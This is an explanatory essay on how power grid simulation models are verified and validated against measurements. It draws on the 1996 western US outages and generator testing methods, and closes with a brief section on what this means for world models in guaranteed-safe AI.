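# Validating power grid models: the standards, the record of mismatch, and what it means for AI world models

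## What grid models are for and what validating one means

Validating a power grid model means comparing its computer simulations with measurements of the real grid. Engineers cannot test a grid's limits by overloading it, so they simulate possible failures and use the results to set operating limits. A wrong simulation can therefore produce a wrong limit, and the error may go unnoticed until a failure occurs. In *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a task force of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, asked how anyone could have confidence in studies built on a model that does not reproduce what engineers have already observed. The task force found that the industry at the time regularly validated models of some individual components, such as power plants, but did not usually validate models of whole interconnected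 grids systematically.

### How an interconnected grid works

The North American grid consists of three grids, or interconnections, one in the east, one in the west and one covering most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current ties link them, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the 2003 failure that cut power to an area of some 50 million people. Within each interconnection, power flows from generators to customers along every available path at once, with more of it taking the paths with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current). Operators mostly cannot send power down a chosen line, so they change the flows by adjusting how much each generator produces. When a line goes out of service, the power it carried shifts immediately to the other lines.

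Most large power stations use synchronous generators, heavy rotating machines whose rotors all turn in step with the grid's alternating voltage, at 60 cycles a second in North America. Electrical forces hold them together. Take two regions with voltages V₁ and V₂, joined by a line of reactance X (the part of impedance that matters most on long lines). The power flowing between them is approximately

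P = (V₁V₂ / X) sin δ

where δ is the angle by which the rotors in the sending region run ahead of those in the receiving region. More power requires a wider angle, up to a maximum at 90 degrees. Beyond that point, widening the angle reduces the flow, nothing pulls the rotors back, and the two regions fall out of step. Engineers call this a loss of synchronism, and it can damage machines and split the grid into islands.

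Frequency reflects the balance between generation and demand. If demand exceeds what the turbines supply, the rotors give up some of their kinetic energy and slow down, and the frequency falls. A governor, the control that sets a turbine's power, responds by letting in more steam, water or gas if the plant has spare capacity and its operators have left the governor free to act. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep power on for the rest.

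Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the energy that flows in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Motors, transformers and heavily loaded lines need it. It does not travel far when lines are heavily loaded, so local sources have to supply it. A synchronous generator's exciter controls how much the generator supplies by setting the current in the rotor's field winding. A stronger field yields more reactive power and supports the voltage. But an exciter has limits, and when a region runs short of reactive power, the voltage can fall until it collapses.

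A protection relay measures quantities such as voltage, current or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when they cross a set threshold, to prevent damage to equipment. Each relay protects its own line or machine, so disconnecting a generator to protect it may worsen a power shortage on the rest of the grid.

The rotors in one region can also swing together against those in another. Power then surges back and forth over the lines between the regions, typically peaking every few seconds. In a healthy grid, the swings die away. The damping ratio measures how quickly they do, and a negative ratio means each swing is larger than the one before. Many exciters have an extra control, a power system stabilizer, which adjusts the field current to damp these oscillations.

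Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind plants connect through power electronics instead, and engineers call them inverter-based resources. Software sets their output within milliseconds, with no rotor tying it to the grid's frequency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US regulator that approves reliability standards. Its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) cites a series of NERC reports that some of these plants cut their output, pause or disconnect during a disturbance, just when the grid needs support.

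### Three kinds of model

A power flow model describes the grid in steady state. It contains the impedance and rating of every line and transformer, the output and reactive capability of each generator, and the demand at each substation. A program uses these data to solve for the voltages and flows at which power balances across the grid. Engineers use the model to find overloaded lines and low voltages, either before a failure or after the grid has settled again. They cannot use it to determine whether the grid would survive the seconds in between, because it does not represent how the grid changes over time.

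For those seconds engineers use a dynamic model. It adds equations for rotors, exciters, governors, some kinds of load and other controls, covering behaviour from a few tens of milliseconds to many seconds. At its centre is the equation of motion of each rotor,

M d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_e

in which M stands for the machine's inertia, P_m for the mechanical power from the turbine and P_e for the electrical power leaving the generator. A short circuit nearby cuts P_e sharply while P_m hardly changes, so the rotor accelerates and δ grows. The simulation advances in small time steps to find out whether the angle comes back. A dynamic run starts from a solved power flow, usually drawn from a base case, the shared data set that describes a whole interconnection. Errors in that starting point carry over into everything that follows.

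The grid carries three alternating currents, one per phase. Most dynamic models are "positive sequence" models, which treat these currents as perfectly balanced and replace their waveforms with slowly changing averages. This works well for heavy rotors but less well for inverters. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025), a draft explanation of the generator standard MOD-026-2, describes the limitations. The models generally miss how an inverter responds to a fault that affects the phases unequally, and they cannot fully represent controls or protection that act on a single phase. They leave out the inverter's actual code. They often fail to reveal unstable controls, conflicts between the controls of neighbouring plants, and inverters that trip in less than one cycle, and they can have numerical problems where there are many inverters and the grid is weak.

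An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model computes the voltage and current waveforms of each phase and can include the manufacturer's real control code. It can therefore reveal problems that positive sequence models miss, if its settings match the equipment in the field. This detail takes computing time and requires data that manufacturers may be reluctant to share, which makes a model of an entire interconnection impractical for routine work. In *IBR Modeling Update*, a set of slides for NERC, Quint argued that planners still need positive sequence models for wide-area studies and should check them against EMT models of the same plants. *EMT Model Development Guidelines*, from PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, also treats both kinds of model as necessary for screening a new inverter-based plant.

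### From simulated failures to transfer limits

Operators run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important single line or generator. The industry calls this the N-1 criterion and each possible failure a contingency. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described rules that gave operators at most 30 minutes after losing one element to make the system ready for the next loss. Operators cannot fully study every combination of flows as it arises, so much of the protection comes from limits calculated beforehand.

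An engineer sets a transfer limit by using a model of the expected conditions and raising the power transfer between two regions in steps. At each step, the program simulates a list of contingencies, and the engineer checks that no line overheats, voltages recover, generators stay synchronized and oscillations die away. The limit on that path is the highest transfer that passes every check, minus a margin.

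A simple case with invented figures shows what hangs on the model. Two identical lines join two regions, and each can carry at most 3,000 MW by the formula above when voltages are normal. If one line fails, the other must take the whole flow, so the engineer sets the limit at 2,700 MW to keep a margin of a tenth. Now suppose that the model credits nearby generators with more reactive power than they can deliver, and that after the failure the voltage at both ends really sags to 90 percent of normal. The product V₁V₂ falls to 81 percent, and the surviving line can carry only 2,430 MW. An operator who keeps to the 2,700 MW limit has broken no rule, yet the grid cannot hold together when the line trips. (A real study is harsher still, because the rotors overshoot before they settle.)

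The opposite error wastes money. If the model shows the sag but the real generators would have held the voltage, the same 10 percent margin gives a limit of about 2,190 MW, and some 500 MW of usable capacity goes unused. NERC wrote in its white paper that optimistic models lead to too little investment or unsafe operation, and eventually to widespread outages, while pessimistic ones lead to over-cautious operation and unnecessary construction. An error over reactive power occurred when engineers simulated a June 2004 disturbance in the western grid. Their model gave nearly 50 percent more reactive response from the Palo Verde nuclear plant than its generators had produced.

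Losing confidence in a model can reduce how much power a line is allowed to carry. Simulations failed to reproduce the western outages of 1996, and the limit on the California-Oregon Intertie fell from 4,800 to 3,200 MW after the outages. Successful validation studies were a key condition for restoring it.

Some planning models cannot be checked directly against measurements because they represent a grid several years ahead, including lines and plants that nobody has built yet. NERC noted that engineers can still check that the parts of the model representing existing equipment agree with an operating model they have validated.

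### Who does what

The people who know a power plant and the people who simulate it usually work for different organisations. The generator owner supplies the model of its plant and is responsible for ensuring that it matches the equipment in service. The transmission planner, which studies a particular part of the network, reviews that model and accepts or rejects it. The planning coordinator, which covers a wider area, sets the model requirements jointly with the planner and compares the model of its part of the system with what the grid did. FERC's 2026 estimate was 1,834 generator owners, 208 transmission planners and 62 planning coordinators. The generator owners include 491 in a recently added category for smaller inverter-based plants.

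Many parties supply the data for one base case, and not all of them know it well. Texas RE, the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, reported in *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* that many generator owners had no access to their own model data and relied on consultants or manufacturers even for basic control settings.

NERC writes the standards that bind these parties. FERC approves them and can order NERC to write new ones, and either body may enforce them. This legal force is fairly recent. The industry set up NERC in 1968, after the northeastern blackout of 1965, as a voluntary organisation that relied on peer pressure. The inquiry into the 2003 blackout made 46 recommendations and ranked mandatory, enforceable standards as the most important. FERC certified NERC for its present role in 2006, under section 215 of the Federal Power Act.

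Regional councils work under NERC, and the western one matters most to the history of validation. The Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), which later became the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), ordered tests of all generators larger than 10 MW after the 1996 outages, well before any national standard was legally binding.

### Verification, validation and calibration

In February 2026 FERC approved two definitions that now apply across all the reliability standards. Model verification means "confirming that model structure and parameter values are representative" of a facility's design and settings, which is done by reviewing documents. Model validation means "comparing simulation results with measurements" to assess how closely the model's behaviour matches the real behaviour. NERC's *Project 2020-06 Verifications of Models and Data for Generators* records that NERC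 worked out the definitions with the industry for use in its standards on both generators and whole systems. Neither definition sets a pass mark, so someone still has to decide how close a match is close enough.

Suppose that a hydroelectric plant has an exciter with a power system stabilizer. The model has the same structure as the owner's drawings and the same stabilizer gain as the settings sheet, so the plant passes verification. Then a component in the stabilizer fails, and no alarm draws attention to it. Some months later a line trips elsewhere, and a phasor measurement unit (PMU), a time-synchronised recorder that takes tens of samples a second, captures the plant's response. An engineer feeds the recorded voltage and frequency into the model. The plant's power swings a few times and settles in the simulation, but it keeps swinging in the recording. The model fails validation even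 though it still matches every document.

The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, used recordings to detect one such fault, a failed stabilizer at a large hydropower generator. NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a summary from the industry group for PMU technology, includes the recordings. The remedy in such a case is to repair the plant. A model altered to match the recordings would describe the broken plant accurately but would be misleading after the repair.

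Paperwork can also be wrong from the start. Texas RE found frequent mismatches between the settings that owners of inverter-based plants reported and the settings in use at the plant, including the voltage thresholds that determine whether a plant rides through a disturbance. A reviewer who has only the reported values would approve a model built on the wrong settings.

Verification catches errors without requiring a disturbance. When experienced staff visited western power plants after 1996 to compare the models with the equipment, they found modern static exciters that the database represented as rotating direct-current machines. They also found stabilizers that were active in the model but out of service at the plant.

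Calibration is the adjustment of a model's parameters until the simulation matches recorded data. It suits a model that has the right structure but some wrong parameter values. If the structure itself is wrong, as with those exciters, tuning may still make the simulation match one recording fairly well, but the match won't reflect how the machine works. NASPI's summary distinguishes parameter errors from structural ones. Bernie LeSieutre of the University of Wisconsin, a speaker at the workshop, stressed that telling them apart takes engineering judgment even when software automates the comparison.

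Older documents use "verification" and "validation" more loosely. At the same workshop, Dmitry Kosterev of Bonneville spoke of "periodic model verification" with PMU data, which the 2026 definitions would call validation. A statement in an older document that a model "has been verified" therefore may not mean that anyone compared it with measurements.

### Why this matters to guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach in which a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A transfer limit rests on a similar but more modest claim, that according to the grid model, no single failure on a given list will bring down the grid. Even if the reasoning is sound, either claim protects people only to the extent that the model is accurate. Grid engineers have spent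 decades finding out how accurate their models are, with lives and money at stake. NERC concluded from that experience that a power system model that reproduces the recordings of an event may no longer apply once conditions on the system change, a warning that applies to any proof about a model.

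## The August 1996 outage and the simulation that showed a stable grid

On 10 August 1996 the western grid broke into four pieces. When engineers later simulated the day's events in the model that western utilities used to set transfer limits, the simulated grid remained stable. Engineers spent many months working out why and never fully agreed on the answer.

### How the grid came apart

It was a hot Saturday, and Canada and the Pacific Northwest were sending a lot of power south to California along two routes. The California-Oregon Intertie consists of three 500-kilovolt (kV) alternating-current lines. The Pacific DC Intertie is a direct-current line running 1,361 km from Celilo, in northern Oregon, to Sylmar, near Los Angeles. Dams on the lower Columbia River, close to the northern ends of both, were running only some of their generators to help migrating fish, so the area had less reactive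 power and fewer heavy rotors than usual to steady the grid. Two 500 kV lines in the region were already out of service after faults, and a transformer near Portland was down for maintenance.

At 15:42:37 the Allston-Keeler line, which was carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree and flashed over. Because of how the circuit breakers at Keeler were arranged, a second 500 kV line disconnected with it. The power shifted to lines east of the Cascade Mountains and to lower-voltage lines around Portland, some of which carried 115 percent of their thermal rating. The voltage angle between Grand Coulee dam in the north and Malin, near the California border, widened from 59 to 69 degrees. Voltages along the lower Columbia fell and stayed low for five minutes.

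Then a relay failure took out one of the overloaded region's smaller lines, and another line sagged into a tree. At 15:47:37 generators at McNary dam began to trip one after another, until thirteen had disconnected. They had been supplying much of the reactive power that held up the local voltage, which required a high field voltage, and the protection on their exciters malfunctioned at that level. Hauer and Dagle (1999) report in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* that the same defective relays had wrongly tripped McNary units five weeks earlier and had apparently been due for maintenance or replacement for about 18 months.

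The loss of McNary set the northern and southern generators swinging against each other about once every four seconds. At first the swings neither grew nor died away. Frequency and exports to California had also fallen. Automatic generation control (AGC), which adjusts selected plants from a control centre to bring both back to target, raised output, mostly at dams on the upper Columbia. This put more load on the strained lines east of the Cascades and pulled voltages down further. The swings began to grow. As the voltage at Celilo fell, the Pacific DC Intertie, which had been delivering constant power, started to oscillate as well. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary trip, relays opened the California-Oregon Intertie.

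The cascade that followed cut off 30,390 MW of demand and 7.49 million customers. An emergency scheme for splitting the grid cleanly into northern and southern parts was out of service, and Hauer and Dagle thought this probably made the break-up more violent. They put the cost to the economy at $2 billion or more.

The recordings contained a warning that damping of the north-south swing was falling. The damping ratio was 8.4 percent at 10:52 that morning, 3.7 percent at 14:52, after one of the earlier line failures, and 3.5 percent after the loss of Allston-Keeler. Hauer and Dagle gave 4 percent as the danger threshold for western oscillations. The control centre had no tool in service for calculating damping as the data arrived, but prototypes existed and might have given the operators about six minutes' warning.

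### The July outage had a different cause

The grid had already broken up once that summer, on 2 July. At 14:24 a line from the Jim Bridger power plant in Wyoming arced to a tree, and a faulty relay tripped the line beside it. Within half a minute the voltage around Boise, Idaho, had collapsed and the failure was spreading. Some 2 million customers lost power. The next day the same relay failed again after an arc, apparently to the same tree, and operators stopped the decline by disconnecting 600 MW of customers near Boise. The Western Systems Coordinating Council's operations committee approved the council's *Disturbance Report* (1996) covering these two events on 19 September, after the larger August outage.

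Venkatasubramanian and Li later found in *Analysis of 1996 Western American Electric Blackouts* that the July failure was a voltage instability. Once both lines from Jim Bridger were gone, Idaho was short of reactive power, and the power flow equations had no valid solution at the existing demand. To check whether the slow oscillations visible in July too were to blame, the researchers altered the simulation until the oscillations were well damped, but the voltage at Boise still collapsed. In August, by contrast, the oscillation itself became unstable.

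The standard model had also missed the July collapse. It let two machines in the Boise area produce far more reactive power than their field-current limiters would have allowed. When the researchers added the limiters and represented part of Idaho's demand as motors, the simulated voltage collapsed much as the real one had.

### What the standard model showed for August

The main study of the August outage came from three engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. Slides on western oscillations from NASPI (2026) still recommend it as a must-read. The engineers set up the power flow from control-centre data recorded just before the last lines failed near Portland, applied the day's sequence of events, and compared the simulated curves with the recorded ones. They wanted the model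 to reproduce the mechanism of the collapse, since utilities would otherwise spend money on the wrong reinforcements. They judged each simulation by four criteria:

1. the frequency and damping of the north-south swing, and how both changed as the event went on;
2. the change in the Pacific DC Intertie from constant power to oscillation;
3. the average course of voltages, line flows and system frequency;
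4. the timing of the swings in different places relative to one another, for instance at Grand Coulee and on the two interties.

The standard data base, which the council had assembled from individual utilities' data, failed badly. The simulated swings soon died out. The voltage did not decay, and power on the California-Oregon Intertie did not climb back after McNary's loss, though it had in the real event. The Pacific DC Intertie kept delivering constant power. The frequency fell when McNary tripped, but by only 60 percent of the recorded drop.

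A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two grids were. If an oscillation has damping ratio ζ, the size of each swing relative to the one before is

exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

Engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian firm that studied the same outage, found that the critical oscillation had a damping ratio of 8.1 percent in the standard model, which makes each swing about 60 percent as large as the last. The final swings in the recording had a damping ratio of −7.62 percent, so each was about 1.6 times as large as the last. An engineer who relied on the standard model would have wrongly concluded that the grid had a comfortable stability margin.

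### Five corrections

Kosterev and colleagues began with the Pacific DC Intertie. Each end of the line had older mercury-arc converters alongside newer solid-state ones with different controls. The database represented each end as a single converter with a simple current regulator. The older converters at Celilo control the current by adjusting when they begin to conduct in each alternating-current cycle. If the voltage sags far enough, they reach the limit of that adjustment and lose control of the current, and another function then transfers control to the Sylmar end. On 10 August, the older converters lost control at the bottom of each voltage swing and regained it at the top, so the power on the line oscillated too. Bonneville's more detailed model, which included all four converter stations and their controls, captured this behavior.

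The engineers next added AGC at Grand Coulee, Chief Joseph and John Day, three dams that had been under its control that afternoon. Dynamic studies typically leave AGC out because most cover too short a time for it to matter, but this disturbance lasted long enough. The simulation now included the extra generation, mostly well north of the interties, that had replaced McNary's output and added to the stress on the lines.

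The error in frequency came largely from the way the model represented steam plants. It assumed that governors on large steam turbines raised output promptly when frequency fell. Many real plants cannot do this, because their operators let the turbine follow the boiler, and a boiler may need minutes to respond. The engineers removed the governors of large steam units across the West from the model and kept only those of hydroelectric units. The simulated dip in frequency then matched the recording very closely.

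The model also had too much voltage support on the lower Columbia. At several dams there, a plant-wide controller brings the generators' reactive output back within their rated capability when it has been too high for some time. Voltages had been low for five minutes before McNary tripped, so these controllers had time to act. Two gas-fired plants were holding a fixed ratio of real to reactive power and gave little voltage support, and at a third plant an operator had reduced the reactive output by hand. After the engineers added all of these to the model, along with the limiters on McNary's exciters, the simulated voltages in the area matched the recorded ones.

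Even after these four changes, the simulated swings had more damping than the real ones, so the engineers then changed how the model represented load. The database treated demand in the Northwest and Canada as constant current, which means it draws less power when voltage falls. Electric motors tend to keep drawing power to turn whatever they are driving. On a hot Saturday in August, much of the demand came from motors in city air conditioners and rural irrigation pumps. The engineers replaced the constant-current loads with a mixture of motors and other types, and the excess damping disappeared.

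The motor assumption was reasonable, but it was an estimate of what customers had switched on, and engineers chose it when damping was the only remaining error. The match in damping is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers kept revising the assumption for years afterwards.

### How close the repaired model came

Kosterev and colleagues used Prony analysis to measure the voltage swings at Malin. The method represents a recorded curve as a sum of oscillations, each of which grows or decays at its own rate.

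| Stage | Recorded frequency | Recorded damping | Simulated frequency | Simulated damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of oscillations | 0.266 Hz | 0% | 0.247 Hz | 0% |
| After AGC raised generation | 0.242 Hz | −2.66% | 0.237 Hz | −2.62% |
| Just before break-up | 0.217 Hz | −7.62% | 0.208 Hz | −6.35% |

The repaired model went unstable at the right time and apparently for the right reasons. Its swings were 7 percent too slow at the beginning and 2 to 4 percent too slow later. Near the end, each simulated swing was about 49 percent larger than the one before, compared with 62 percent in the recording. The engineers also found that the simulated Pacific DC Intertie changed its behaviour as the real one had, the average voltages and flows agreed, and the relative timing of the swings was close. Their criteria listed the quantities to compare but set no tolerances, so "very good agreement"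 was their own judgment.

The recorded values are also estimates. Hauer and Dagle put the damping just before the break-up at −6.3 percent, which differs from the −7.62 percent in the table by about as much as the simulation does. For 15:47:40, soon after the first McNary trip, they gave −3.1 percent, while Kosterev and colleagues found roughly zero for a period that began ten seconds later. Since two analyses of the same event differ this much, it would be unwise to read much into a difference of one percentage point.

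### The engineers supplied the trips

Both the standard and the repaired model took the sequence of events as an input. Kosterev and colleagues wrote that they simulated "the August 10th sequence of events" with the modified data base. In their separate reconstruction, Venkatasubramanian and Li likewise disconnected the McNary units one by one to match the plant's recorded output. The repaired model reproduced the grid's response to the McNary trips, but it could not have predicted them, because the fault lay in protection equipment, which grid models often leave out.

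When Kosterev and colleagues ran the case without the McNary trips, the simulated grid remained stable. So in their account, the outage depended on those trips. An engineer using the model on the morning of 10 August would have had to think of the trips and enter them by hand to foresee the outage.

Venkatasubramanian and Li used their own repaired model to simulate the grid as it stood just before the final trips. Removing one line of the California-Oregon Intertie was enough to produce growing oscillations, so the grid already violated the N-1 criterion. Because planners routinely simulate the loss of each important line, a good model could have helped them find this problem beforehand.

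They also calculated how much power the intertie could carry before the damping reached zero. With Allston-Keeler in service, the limit was about 4,860 MW. It fell to 4,570 MW once that line and its neighbour were out, to 4,385 MW after the trips near Portland, and to 4,230 MW after McNary was lost and AGC responded. The actual flow was about 4,400 MW and the intertie's rating was 4,800 MW, so an operator could have stayed well within the rating while the grid's real limit dropped below the flow.

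The two reconstructions disagree on some points. In Venkatasubramanian and Li's, the trips near Portland had already pushed the damping slightly below zero before McNary's loss, though the swings would have grown so slowly that operators could have intervened. When the researchers tripped all of McNary at once without those earlier trips, the simulated grid stayed stable, because losing the plant also reduced the flow to California. They had tuned part of the load to match the damping observed at the start, so small differences around zero can't show which reconstruction is right. Their simulated frequency at Tacoma also fell only to 59.94 Hz, compared with about 59.87 Hz in the recording, even though they too had blocked the governors on steam plants.

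### A different model that also fitted

In a comment printed with the paper by Kosterev and colleagues, Kip Morison, Solomon Yirga and Prabha Kundur of Powertech Labs reported that they had reproduced the growing oscillations without any motor models. When they increased the share of demand that draws constant power whatever the voltage, damping fell sharply. They attributed the instability to the way groups of western generators swing against one another over long lines, and thought it would have occurred even if voltages had been closer to normal. They thought the DC line and AGC had some effect but did not cause the instability. Retuning the power system stabilizers at three plants in southern California removed the growing oscillations from their simulation.

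Bonneville's engineers replied that a computer program can be made to produce growing oscillations in several ways. They said that Powertech had modelled loads in the Northwest and British Columbia as constant-power without regard to what customers were actually using, and that it had no physical basis for raising a control limit on the DC line from 5 to 9 degrees, which it did to imitate the line's behaviour. A model fitted in this way to one set of conditions might not fit another. They also thought a voltage collapse or a loss of synchronism would probably have broken up the grid if the oscillations had not.

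The dispute mattered because the two analyses favoured different remedies. Powertech's favoured retuning stabilizers. Bonneville's favoured changing the DC line's controls and adding capacitors to support voltage and shorten the electrical distance between north and south. In Bonneville's simulations, adding capacitors at a few substations would have prevented the outage. Both models could match the recorded swings, so a utility could not choose a remedy from the match alone. Bonneville had the better case on the loads because its assumption described the equipment that people use on a hot day, but it had no direct measurement of how much of the demand came from motors.

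Its case about the DC line was less secure. It relied partly on the timing of swings on the DC line relative to those on the alternating-current lines, but Hauer and Dagle pointed out that the older recording system could delay one channel relative to another by as much as half a second. For a swing that repeats about every 4.3 seconds, that is an error of about 40 degrees, nearly enough to account for the timing differences the analysis relied on. They regarded the DC line's part in the outage as an open question.

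### What followed

The mismatch soon led to lower transmission limits in the West. Along with the cut to 3,200 MW on the California-Oregon Intertie, the limit on the Pacific DC Intertie fell from 3,100 to 2,000 MW. Together the two cuts removed 2,700 MW, about a third of the routes' combined capacity. NERC reported that restoring the DC limit, too, depended on successful validation studies. Bonneville's engineers reported that the poor model of the DC line in the council's software led to a further 150 MW reduction in operating limits for the summer of 1997.

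The simulations covered little more than a minute of grid behaviour, but according to NERC, building the starting power flow model took nearly a year and getting a good match took six more months. The journal received the Bonneville paper on 29 July 1997, less than a year after the outage, so either the two stages overlapped or NERC's total includes later refinements. Meanwhile, western utilities adopted the model changes for their transfer studies on an interim basis, and the council recommended blocking steam governors in both planning and operating studies.

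John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who also commented on the paper, wrote that a council working group had reported nearly all of the model's faults between 1988 and 1994, with the possible exception of those in the DC line. The group had found that the models understated the danger of slow swings between Canada and California and overstated the danger of a faster 0.7 Hz oscillation, which was getting most of the planners' attention. It had also warned that the slow swings could become important as imports from Canada grew. In their reply, Kosterev and colleagues acknowledged that the council had approved recommendations from its modelling and oscillation groups but had not carried them out.

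After the outage, the council ordered generator tests and also required owners to demonstrate how much reactive power their machines could actually produce.

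## Testing a generator and correcting its model

The generator tests that the western council ordered after 1996 showed that the vast majority of models needed revision (Kosterev, 2013). Some had the wrong control settings, and others had the wrong structure. Engineers have two main ways to find such errors. They can stage a test by disturbing the plant and recording its response, or they can wait for a disturbance on the grid and play the recording back through the model.

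### Inspecting the plant and choosing a model

About a month before a staged test, the engineer asks the owner for control diagrams, ratings, protection settings and the settings of the exciter, governor and stabilizer. NERC's *Power Plant Model Verification and Testing for Synchronous Machines* (2018), a voluntary guideline, says that for machines built since about the 1980s, the manufacturer's figures for the generator's electrical properties are likely to be more accurate than anything a field test can produce. But the control gains on the same data sheet are often factory defaults, because commissioning staff adjust the real gains to suit the local grid and often nobody updates the sheet.

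The engineer then inspects the equipment and chooses equations of the right form. A rotating exciter is a small generator that feeds the field winding of the main one. Its own magnetic field takes time to build up, so its output lags behind the control signal. A static exciter rectifies power, usually drawn from the main generator's terminals. It changes the field voltage almost at once, but its maximum output falls with the terminal voltage. Western inspectors had found static exciters modelled as rotating ones, which gave the models the wrong speed and the wrong limits. The stabilizers that were working in the model but out of service at the plant were a more dangerous error, because they gave the simulated grid damping that the real one lacked.

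According to NERC's 2010 white paper, the western programme improved exciter models more than other models, particularly those of older analog controls. The visits also let engineers retune or repair controls that were working badly. NASPI reported that the settings of analog controls tend to drift over the years, while plants with digital controls usually start with good models that stay accurate.

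### Measuring reactive capability

To measure how a generator produces reactive power, the engineer holds its real power steady and changes the field current in steps, from the point where the machine absorbs as much reactive power as it safely can to the point where it supplies the most. The steps all go in one direction, because the iron retains some magnetism and a reversal would distort the readings. The engineer takes about six to twelve readings, then repeats the test at other loads, typically near zero, at part load and above 90 percent.

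These readings show how the iron saturates. As the field current rises, each further increase produces less additional magnetism, and so less additional reactive power. When Bonneville compared measurements from large hydroelectric plants with simulations, almost every model produced much more reactive power than the real machine at the same terminal voltage, field current and real power. NERC's white paper traced the error to how the simulation programs modeled saturation, so better data for each machine would not have fixed it. A newer generator model, GENTPJ, makes saturation also depend on stator current, and engineers use the field readings to set the parameter for this effect.

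The test may end early because the surrounding grid cannot absorb or supply more reactive power without its voltage moving too far. The generator's reactive power limits then go unmeasured, and the engineer has to extrapolate them from the readings and the manufacturer's curves.

### Disturbing the plant on purpose

For the dynamic tests, the engineer records at least the stator and field voltages and currents, typically at 10,000 to 25,000 samples a second. An experienced engineer can usually test one unit in half a day to a day.

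**Load rejection** checks the inertia. The engineer runs the unit at 5 to 20 percent of its output and opens the breaker that connects it to the grid. The turbine is still driving the rotor, but no electrical power leaves the machine, so the rotor speeds up. Its inertia constant H, the energy stored at normal speed divided by the machine's rating, is

H = ΔP / (2 Δf/Δt)

where ΔP is the lost load as a fraction of the rating and Δf/Δt is the initial rise in frequency each second, as a fraction of normal frequency. In an example from the 2018 guideline, a unit rated at 78.4 MVA was producing 5.84 MW when the breaker opened, and its frequency rose by 1.30 Hz in 1.615 seconds. That gives an H of about 2.8 seconds.

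NERC advises engineers to use this result to check the manufacturer's figure, not to replace it. The result is imprecise because the governor starts to act, friction slows the rotor, and the engineer has to choose where to draw a line along the recorded curve. The manufacturer's figure sometimes covers only the generator, which can make H much too low for a large steam unit, where the turbine often has most of the inertia. The opposite error, an H that is too high, makes the simulated grid look more stable than the real one.

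**A voltage-reference step** tests the exciter. With the unit on line, the engineer changes the voltage setpoint by 2 to 4 percent, holds it for 10 to 20 seconds and records the terminal voltage, field voltage and reactive power. The engineer does this with the stabilizer off to isolate the voltage regulator's response, then with the stabilizer on to see how much damping the stabilizer adds. The second test is run near full load, where oscillations are most likely.

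But this step mainly excites the unit's local oscillation, usually at 1 to 4 Hz. The swings that broke up the western grid were much slower, with a period of about four seconds, and stabilizers are required mainly to damp such slow swings. Engineers therefore also inject a sine wave, vary its frequency, and compare the size and timing of the stabilizer's output with the model's. NERC describes the stabilizer's overall gain as its most important parameter and perhaps the hardest to check.

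**A speed-reference step** tests the governor. The engineer shifts the reference by 0.5 to 1 percent at a hydroelectric plant, and by 0.1 to 0.5 percent at a steam or gas plant, where mechanical stress is more of a concern. The step has to enter the controls ahead of any deadband (the small range of frequency error that the governor ignores), or the test will bypass it.

Hydroelectric turbines respond in an unexpected way. When the gates open, the pressure at the turbine drops before the water in the pipe has had time to accelerate, so the power falls before it rises. For an ideal turbine and a small, sudden gate movement ΔG, the change in power after t seconds is

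ΔP = (1 − 3e^(−2t/T_w)) ΔG

where T_w, the time the water takes to get up to speed, is typically between 0.5 and 4 seconds at full load. A model that leaves out the water will miss this initial dip.

The engineer simulates each test and adjusts the uncertain parameters until the simulated curves match the recorded ones. Different sets of parameters can sometimes produce the same curve, so it helps to fix any values already known from the manufacturer's data or steady-state measurements, leaving fewer to adjust. The fit is more convincing if the model also matches data not used in the fit, such as the response to a step of a different size or a later disturbance on the grid. Quint (2016) advised engineers to avoid numerical curve fitting and warned that "a matching response does not mean a verified model".

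### Playing back a real disturbance

Playback starts with a recording from a PMU or similar device, usually at the point where the plant meets the grid. The engineer simulates the plant's model by itself and sets the voltage and frequency at its terminals to the recorded values. The program calculates how much real and reactive power the model would send out, and the engineer compares both with the record. Since the recorded voltage and frequency replace the rest of the grid, errors in the models of other plants, lines and loads cannot affect the result.

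The recorder has to be fast, and NERC recommends 60 samples a second. *Model Validation Using Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (Silverstein, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2011 event in which the output of a Dominion Virginia Power plant swung by a few hundred megawatts every few seconds. A faulty stabilizer at a neighbouring plant caused the swings. Ordinary control-room data, which arrive every 2 to 4 seconds, showed only changes that took several minutes.

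Bonneville began monitoring generators with PMUs in 1999. In 2001 it used the recordings to correct a model for the first time, for the dam at The Dalles. Kosterev (2014) reported in *Power Plant Model Validation* that Bonneville was monitoring 130 generators at 12 conventional plants, with a combined output of 21,145 MW, and 11 wind plants with 1,200 MW. Recordings like these let a transmission planner independently check a generator owner's model.

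Staged tests are expensive if the plant has to disconnect from the grid, because it burns fuel without earning anything and the owner may have to hire a contractor. Two testing firms can also produce materially different models of the same plant, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014). Playback avoids the lost output, and engineers can repeat it up to ten times a year, according to NASPI. However, it needs a reasonable starting model and depends on the disturbances that happen to occur. Engineers can confirm a normal governor deadband of 0.036 Hz fairly easily this way, but a much wider one would be hard to check. In the eastern grid in 2016, the frequency dipped to 59.97 Hz or lower in 75 percent of hours, but to 59.95 Hz or lower in only 10 percent.

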